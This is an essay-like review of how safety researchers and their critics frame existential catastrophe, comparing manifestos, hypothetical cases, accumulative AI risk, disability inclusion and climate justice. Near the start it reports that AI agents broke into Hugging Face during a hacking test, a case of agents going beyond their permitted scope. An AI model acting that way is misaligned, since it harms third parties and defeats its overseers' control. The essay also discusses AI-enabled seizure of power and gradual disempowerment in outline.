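Critics often combine the displacement charge with the claim that AI catastrophe is mere speculation. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, for example, El Louadi (2025) sorts the risks of AI into observable ones, such as job losses, bias and concentrated power, and speculative ones, such as a superintelligent system with dangerous goals. For the speculative risks he records "none observed". He concludes that the fear of extinction works mainly as an ideological distraction from the power of a few companies.

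The part of the critique about speculation became weaker in July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a test of their hacking skills.

El Louadi had written that current systems lacked "autonomous strategic awareness". Whether or not the agents had such awareness, they broke into a real company during what was supposed to be a test. That is much closer to the scenarios he dismissed than anything he had to consider in 2025. But the incident was very far from extinction, and it did not show that AI can improve itself without human help, which is another step in the argument he rejects. A critic can still think extinction is unlikely, but can no longer say that loss of control has never happened.

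The displacement charge does not depend on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Someone could believe that AI will probably cause one and also that safety researchers neglect racism, or could think extinction impossible and see no sign that talk of it has harmed anybody. Better evidence of danger makes it more reasonable to spend money on safety, but it does not show whom that money will protect.

The victim of the break-in was one company, Hugging Face, rather than humanity as a whole. OpenAI built the agents and ran the test. If similar agents attacked hospitals, the patients at greatest risk might be those whose hospitals had old software and no security staff. A safety researcher could reduce the chance of such an attack without knowing which hospitals those were, but would need that information to decide where to send help first.

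## Comparing the framings on the same catastrophes

AI safety researchers and their critics usually write about different dangers, which makes it hard to tell how much they disagree. Comparing what each group would say about the same catastrophe is more revealing.

### Three manifestos about AI

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) came close to such a comparison by reading three manifestos side by side. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, warns that AI is likely to kill everyone unless governments halt or strictly control its development. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wants companies to develop technology as fast as they can. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded, studies how AI harms marginalised communities.

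Oldenburg and Papyshev treated each text as a "sociotechnical imaginary", Jasanoff's term for a shared vision of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to bring about. They asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what science is for, and how much people can still change.

MIRI expects that whoever controls a superintelligent system will gain power only briefly before the system escapes control and all of humanity loses. It wants governments to create an international "off switch". Andreessen thinks entrepreneurs drive progress, free markets spread the benefits to everyone, and regulators get in the way. DAIR argues that AI strengthens those who already have power. It wants communities to help design research and be paid for their work, and it considers refusing to build a technology a legitimate choice.

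Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three manifestos are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. But a doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics is not a fatalist. All three manifestos urge people to act, so they are better evidence of how few remedies each group considers than of determinism.

As an alternative, Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to test rules on a small scale, record the harm that AI does, compensate the victims and revise the rules. This would work well for a biased hiring system, whose victims can complain, but badly for extinction. They raise this objection themselves and reply that most AI failures so far have been gradual and visible, so regulators can learn from them, as nuclear regulators could from accidents such as Three Mile Island. They leave open whether the comparison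 holds.

The study uses only one text for each group, does not explain how these ideas reach policymakers, and leaves Indigenous views for later research. Each manifesto describes the danger its writers care about most, so we can't learn from comparing them what DAIR would say about the death of everyone or what MIRI would say about the destruction of one people.

### Four cases and three advisers

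Four imaginary cases allow a more direct comparison. In the first, a virus escapes from a government weapons laboratory and kills everyone within weeks. In the second, the United States and Russia fight a nuclear war, and after the famine it causes, only Australia, New Zealand and a few other countries still function. In the third, a government kills half of a people numbering one million, seizes their land and sends the surviving children to other families. In the fourth, the heads of an AI company and a few officials use its systems to take control of every army. Nobody can ever remove them, but they keep everyone fed and healthy.

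Suppose three advisers comment on each case. The unified adviser treats humanity as one subject and asks how much of its long-term potential remains. The distributional adviser asks who faces the danger, who bears the losses and who is protected. The relational adviser asks which ties among individuals, peoples, places and generations have broken. People often combine these views, but separating them shows what each contributes.

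| Case | Adviser | Main harm | Who is responsible | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone dies | Unified | All present lives and the whole future | Humanity, for failing to protect itself | Safer laboratories, early warning, refuges |
| | Distributional | All present lives, lost to a risk that one state imposed | The government that ran the laboratory | Close it, and charge states for the risks they create |
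| | Relational | All present lives and every people, with no heirs | The government, for betraying its duties to other peoples | A ban that other peoples can help to enforce |
| Nuclear winter | Unified | Billions of deaths and a lower chance of recovery | Humanity, for keeping the arsenals | Prevent war, and help survivors rebuild |
| | Distributional | Billions of deaths, mostly outside the warring countries | The nuclear-armed states, and exporters that hoard food | Disarmament, grain stores, promises to keep exporting |
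| | Relational | Billions of deaths and the end of many peoples | The warring states, and countries that turn refugees away | Agreements on refuge that keep communities together |
| One people destroyed | Unified | 500,000 deaths and a very small loss of potential | The government | Action on other moral grounds |
| | Distributional | Deaths and theft concentrated on one group | The government and whoever gained the land | Protection, prosecution, return of the land |
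| | Relational | Deaths, and social death for the survivors | The government and the institutions that took the children | Return of the children and the land, support for the language |
| Permanent control | Unified | Lost potential, unless the rulers use their power well | The rulers | Prevent takeovers and keep options open |
| | Distributional | A monopoly of power, even if incomes are equal | The rulers and those who financed them | Divide control of AI beforehand |
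| | Relational | Nobody can refuse, question or leave | The rulers and those who obeyed them | Institutions that depend on consent |

The advisers agree most about the virus. All of them want to prevent it, and none thinks another case is worse. They differ mainly about blame. *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* (McLaughlin, 2024) notes that Ord advises against apportioning blame and against making humanity's future a cause of the left or the right. That may help to hold a coalition together, but it doesn't settle who should pay for safer laboratories. A unified adviser could name the government responsible without giving up any important part of her view. If an asteroid killed everyone instead, there would be no culprit, and the advisers would disagree even less.

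After a nuclear winter, the unified adviser wants to know whether the survivors can rebuild. If they can, the war was a global catastrophe but not an existential one, and it makes no difference to her which countries survived. The distributional adviser thinks it matters a great deal that people starved because of a war their governments had not joined. She would also point out, as Sundaram and Mani do, that the Security Council has enforced the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons but never the promise to disarm made by the five recognised nuclear states, which are its permanent members.

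The advisers disagree most about the destruction of one people. It barely changes humanity's potential, so the unified adviser has to condemn it on other moral grounds. One remedy is to widen the meaning of existential risk. McLaughlin cites Christian Huggel and colleagues, for whom an existential risk can threaten a person, a community, a state or humankind. The wider definition gives the people's destruction a name that matches its seriousness, but it doesn't help a government decide which existential risk to deal with first.

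The advisers agree about permanent control if the rulers are cruel. If the rulers are kind, agreement depends largely on how the unified adviser measures potential. Suppose the rulers produce a future worth 95 percent of what free people would have achieved. The takeover was then not an existential catastrophe under a definition that requires the loss of a large fraction of humanity's potential value. Ord, who values humanity as a moral agent, could still object that almost everyone has lost the power to act. The relational adviser would also object, because even comfortable subjects can't hold their rulers to account or leave.

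Permanent loss of control might also happen without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) examines how people could lose their influence to AI little by little. It takes up Bostrom's idea of a slow "whimper" that erodes our potential or core values. Bostrom warned that early choices could decide whether this happens. He later imagined a civilisation that kept growing after it had optimised away consciousness, and called it a Disneyland with no children. In a gradual case, each company that replaces its managers with software contributes a little to the loss. The distributional adviser could say who profited, but would struggle to name anyone who caused the whole loss.

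### Is extinction different in kind?

Parfit thought the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of people was far smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. The advisers can test his judgement on the virus. If the virus spared 10,000 people on one island, all three would be glad, but for different reasons. The unified adviser would see a chance of recovering the whole future. The distributional adviser would count the 10,000 lives spared. The relational adviser would see that one people had survived, though thousands of other peoples had not.

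The end of a people is as final as human extinction, but outsiders can still remember that people and punish those who destroyed it. Human extinction leaves no outsiders, which is a good reason to call it different in kind.

But we can't work out how much to spend on preventing extinction just by calling it different in kind. We could do that only if extinction were infinitely worse than any other loss, and then we would have to accept the certain deaths of 99 percent of humanity to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the last 1 percent.

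McLaughlin considers another explanation of why extinction is special, from the philosopher Johann Frick. Frick argues that humanity has "final value", meaning that it is worth preserving for its own sake, because of capacities such as language, moral reasoning, and the appreciation of art and science. On this view, each generation has a reason to sustain humanity, even if humanity could end without anybody suffering. This doesn't require maximising the number of future lives, so Frick's argument doesn't rely on the huge totals that trouble Bostrom's critics.

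McLaughlin has two doubts about using this value in debates over climate change. Any path from warming to extinction would involve enormous suffering, which already gives people a stronger reason to act. He also worries that a list that includes rational thought and scientific knowledge could present the ideals of the European Enlightenment as the value of the whole species.

Frick could answer the second doubt by relying on capacities found in every people, such as language and music. But people in Australia and New Zealand who survived a nuclear winter would have all these capacities, so final value would survive even though thousands of languages disappeared. To account for that loss, Frick would also have to value the variety of human life.

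### Different spending or only different reasons?

When a danger threatens everybody and its remedy protects everybody, the advisers can often support the same budget for different reasons. Sundaram and Mani give the example of an international asteroid-warning network. In late 2024 astronomers found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that seemed to have more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. It was large enough to destroy a city but not to end civilisation. The network shared the data with governments and organised further observations, which ruled out the impact. A warning system that many people support because they fear extinction was therefore just as useful for checking whether one city was in danger.

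Much of the technical work in AI safety could be useful for more than preventing extinction. Roytburg and Miller trace the field's research agenda to five engineering problems, including stopping a system from causing unwanted side effects and finding ways to supervise work that people can't easily check. A better way to supervise AI could help a hospital as well as a government trying to prevent extinction.

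Estimates of different outcomes can lead to different budgets. Sundaram and Mani report that Cassidy and Mani put the chance of a civilisation-threatening volcanic eruption this century as high as 1 in 6, while Ord put the existential risk from volcanoes at 1 in 10,000. Cassidy and Mani argue that low estimates leave preparation for eruptions underfunded. The figures are compatible because an eruption can ruin harvests across the world without destroying humanity's long-term potential. A government that wants to prevent famine should use the first estimate, while a foundation that cares only about existential risk would use the second and probably spend its money elsewhere.

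A made-up example shows how large the disagreement can become. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of nuclear winter this century, and a foundation can fund one of two projects. A refuge in New Zealand would add one percentage point to the chance that civilisation recovers. Grain stores in countries that import their food would save 50 million people but would not affect the chance of recovery.

Using Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, the refuge has an expected value of 10^12 lives (0.01 × 0.01 × 10^16) and the grain stores 500,000 (0.01 × 5 × 10^7). A unified adviser who trusts these figures would choose the refuge because its expected value is two million times as high, while the distributional adviser would choose the grain.

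But grain might also help civilisation recover, because people who can eat have less reason to fight over food and can keep their schools and hospitals running. If it raised the chance of recovery by the same one percentage point as the refuge, both projects would benefit the future equally, and the 50 million lives saved would make grain the better choice. Nobody knows how large either effect would be. Part of the disagreement over spending is therefore about how societies recover, and research could narrow it.

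Protecting a people of a million from destruction may have no measurable effect on whether humanity survives.

### Can numbers outweigh the loss of a people?

Some conflicts between fairness and preventing large death tolls are unavoidable. Keeney's theorem shows that sharing a risk more equally can make the largest disasters more likely. Deciding what to do is harder when one of the possible losses is the end of a people.

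An analyst could add a fixed penalty whenever a people disappears, perhaps equal to ten million deaths on top of the actual deaths. This would have a large effect if the analyst counted only living people. But on Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion is also worth ten million lives (10^-9 × 10^16), which would cancel the penalty. A larger penalty would only require a larger reduction in risk to cancel it. An infinite penalty would commit the analyst to letting billions die to save a community of 200.

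Another approach treats the survival of peoples as a limit on what governments may do rather than as a quantity to maximise. A government might sometimes have to rescue a large city before a small people, but it must not destroy the small people to make the city slightly safer. This follows the ordinary distinction between failing to save someone and killing them.

The limit could have exceptions. Suppose the escaped virus has reached one valley, and the army can save everybody else only by closing the roads. If the army does nothing, the people in the valley will die along with everyone else, so closing the roads does not make them worse off. Some might choose it themselves. Flooding the valley for a dam that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would be very different, because the people there would certainly lose their home and be almost no safer.

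We can settle these two cases by comparing what each people would lose with what its own members would gain, but this doesn't settle the cases in between. If a dam lowered the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, the people in the valley would have a strong reason to accept it, but they might still refuse. A relational adviser would give great weight to their refusal, while a unified adviser would probably override it. Asking them early and offering them good land elsewhere makes such a conflict less likely.

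### From small harms to a common disaster

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) tries to reconcile the framings by tracing a path from present harms to a catastrophe for everyone. Most writers on existential risk from AI have imagined what she calls a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

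She uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to describe how this could happen. A fault in one place spreads through the connections, and other parts amplify it, as when one power station fails and overloads the rest. Past a threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. She applies this to the economy, politics and the armed forces. For example, job losses might increase anger at the government, which might respond with more surveillance, causing more anger.

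Her main example is a "perfect storm" in 2040, which she calls MISTER after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI-generated fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories can design dangerous pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. None of these problems would have to end civilisation by itself.

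The scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows how a collapse might happen rather than how likely it is. Small harms accumulate only if they occur faster than people repair them. A society that starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 5 a year and regains 4 will have lost half after 50 years, but it won't decline if it regains all 5. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but leaves setting the critical thresholds to later research. Without those thresholds, a government can't tell which harms are pushing its society towards collapse.

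Her hypothesis also changes the account of what causes the catastrophe more than the account of who suffers it. She keeps "humanity" as the subject because most researchers and AI companies already write that way, and she accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. Her hypothesis therefore gives no reason to correct an injustice that endangers only a small group, and neither does the argument that present AI harms could make other existential risks worse.

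*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) shows how researchers can use the hypothesis to widen their agenda. It argues that declining shared prosperity, poorer learning and unequal access to AI could polarise societies and eventually lead to catastrophe, so AI safety researchers should study work alongside the more familiar dangers. This argument is more persuasive when millions of jobs are lost than when one town loses 500.

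### Including people in their own rescue

Wells-Jensen and Beard (2023), in *We Have to Include Everyone*, combine concern for humanity with concern for particular groups in another way, by arguing that excluding people makes everyone less safe. Sheri Wells-Jensen, who is blind, once watched drama students improvise a scene in which they and a blind companion were in a burning living room. In every version somebody rescued the blind character, although a blind person might be the best guide through a dark, smoke-filled house.

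Wells-Jensen and Beard draw on the social model of disability, which holds that people's differences become disabilities because of how society is arranged. For example, a wheelchair user can't enter a building that has only stairs until someone adds a ramp. Disaster planners who think only about how to rescue disabled people overlook what those people could do for others. By one estimate they cite, about 1.6 billion people, a fifth of the world's population, are disabled.

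A global catastrophe could greatly increase that share. Wells-Jensen and Beard cite a rule of thumb that natural disasters injure about three people for each one they kill, and wars about nine. At those ratios, a catastrophe that killed 10 percent of humanity would injure between a third of the survivors (30 ÷ 90) and all of them (90 ÷ 90). They warn that the ratios vary widely. The ratios also come from events like earthquakes and battles, so they may not apply to a famine or an epidemic. But even far fewer injuries would slow recovery if the only workplaces were designed for people without disabilities.

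This gives the unified adviser a good reason to want accessible schools, laboratories and shelters. Wells-Jensen and Beard also think disabled people's experience of adapting to surroundings that others designed could help them improve forecasting and space travel. They acknowledge that some of this evidence is anecdotal. Their claim that the species needs inclusion to survive is too strong, because humanity has survived a long history of exclusion.

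They recommend inclusion out of "pragmatic calculation" as well as moral duty, and they need both reasons. The calculation supports including a blind engineer who can help rebuild a power station, but gives much less support for including someone who needs constant care and can't help. She has the same claim to food and shelter, but it has to rest on what people owe her rather than on her usefulness to humanity.

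### Combining them in policy

The recommendations in Sundaram and Mani's 2025 review, taken from Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes, show how far an approach that studies whole systems can go. Governments usually manage one hazard at a time, with separate treaties for nuclear and biological weapons. Kemp and Rhodes want policies that address several risks and their causes together, and more research on the limits beyond which civilisation might break down. They also want United Nations bodies to check that their actions don't undermine one another, look further ahead and prepare for the worst scenarios.

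A distributional adviser could support all of these recommendations, but she would notice that they leave open who should pay and whom to protect first. The relational adviser would ask whose consent the policies need. In their conclusion, Sundaram and Mani criticise the field's lack of diversity, but bringing in more researchers from Africa and Asia wouldn't answer these questions by itself.

The review contains a better example elsewhere of a policy that combines the framings. The draft pandemic agreement that governments finalised in April 2025 included a system for sharing pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them, along with research capacity in more parts of the world. A country that reports a new virus helps everyone, but has less reason to do so if richer countries use its samples to make vaccines that its own people can't get. Sharing the vaccines is fairer and could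 also lead countries to report the next virus sooner.

### How theories of climate justice leave out extinction

Critics often complain that existential risk researchers neglect justice. McLaughlin finds the opposite gap in analytic philosophy, where theorists of climate justice say very little about extinction, although climate protesters talk about it constantly. He thinks it is reasonable to worry that warming could end the species, though he doesn't claim this is likely.

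Philosophers of climate justice mainly debate how to share the expense of reducing emissions and of adapting to the warming that remains. They start by assuming a limit on how much damage from warming is acceptable, which Simon Caney calls the Just Target. Caney considers a demanding version, in which warming must not worsen inequality, and a weaker one, in which everyone must still be able to live a decent life. Darrel Moellendorf holds that warming must not prolong global poverty.

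Any climate that met one of these targets would be far from catastrophic. Extinction therefore never comes up as a separate problem, and aiming for the targets doesn't require a theory of what would make it bad. This is a plausible explanation for the silence about extinction, though McLaughlin admits he can't prove it.

The assumption holds only if people do their part, and they haven't. Moellendorf now thinks that governments will probably miss even the 1.5°C target unless they deliberately cool the planet on a large scale. McLaughlin concludes that philosophers need to consider what justice requires when most countries have failed to meet its demands, and extinction may then become relevant again.

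Writers in the two fields can also judge the same failure very differently. William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, wrote in 2022 that "we are making great progress on climate change", while the philosopher Henry Shue has called the political response "shamefully and pathetically unambitious". MacAskill accepts that the world will miss its targets, while Shue measures governments against what they owe to the people that warming will hurt. MacAskill expects rich countries to adapt even to 7 to 10°C of warming, a claim that several climate scientists strongly dispute. Even if he is right, what would happen to people in poorer countries remains largely open.

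McLaughlin looks for ways to bring extinction back into theories of climate justice. One uses Scheffler's claim that people's lives would lose much of their meaning if they knew that nobody would come after them. In a 2021 survey on climate anxiety, many young people said that humanity was doomed, but their fear and anger had not generally turned into complete despair. This counts somewhat against Scheffler's claim. But the respondents also feared for themselves and their families, so the survey can't show how they would react to extinction alone.

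McLaughlin thinks it is more promising to ask what people may do to resist. A large enough danger might justify tactics beyond peaceful, open lawbreaking. Malm has defended sabotaging fossil fuel equipment and deflating the tyres of large cars, partly because he thinks the survival of everything people value is at stake. McLaughlin replies that serious injustice could justify some of these tactics even without a threat of extinction. He also worries that an emergency can be used to justify anything, as when supporters of artificially cooling the planet argue that there is no time for the usual objections.

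This is close to what Hobson and Corry fear from governments that claim to protect humanity, except that here protesters with little power are making the claim. A small group that deflates tyres can do far less damage than a state with emergency powers. But the group would still be deciding for others what humanity's survival requires, and McLaughlin notes that it might alienate the mass movement it needs.

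Protesters can speak for humanity and for a particular people at the same time. In a 2020 open letter to world leaders, Nemonte Nenquimo, who co-founded an Indigenous-led alliance against rainforest destruction in Ecuador, wrote that Indigenous peoples were fighting to protect both their way of life and life on Earth. She could combine the two appeals because the loss of the forest threatens both.
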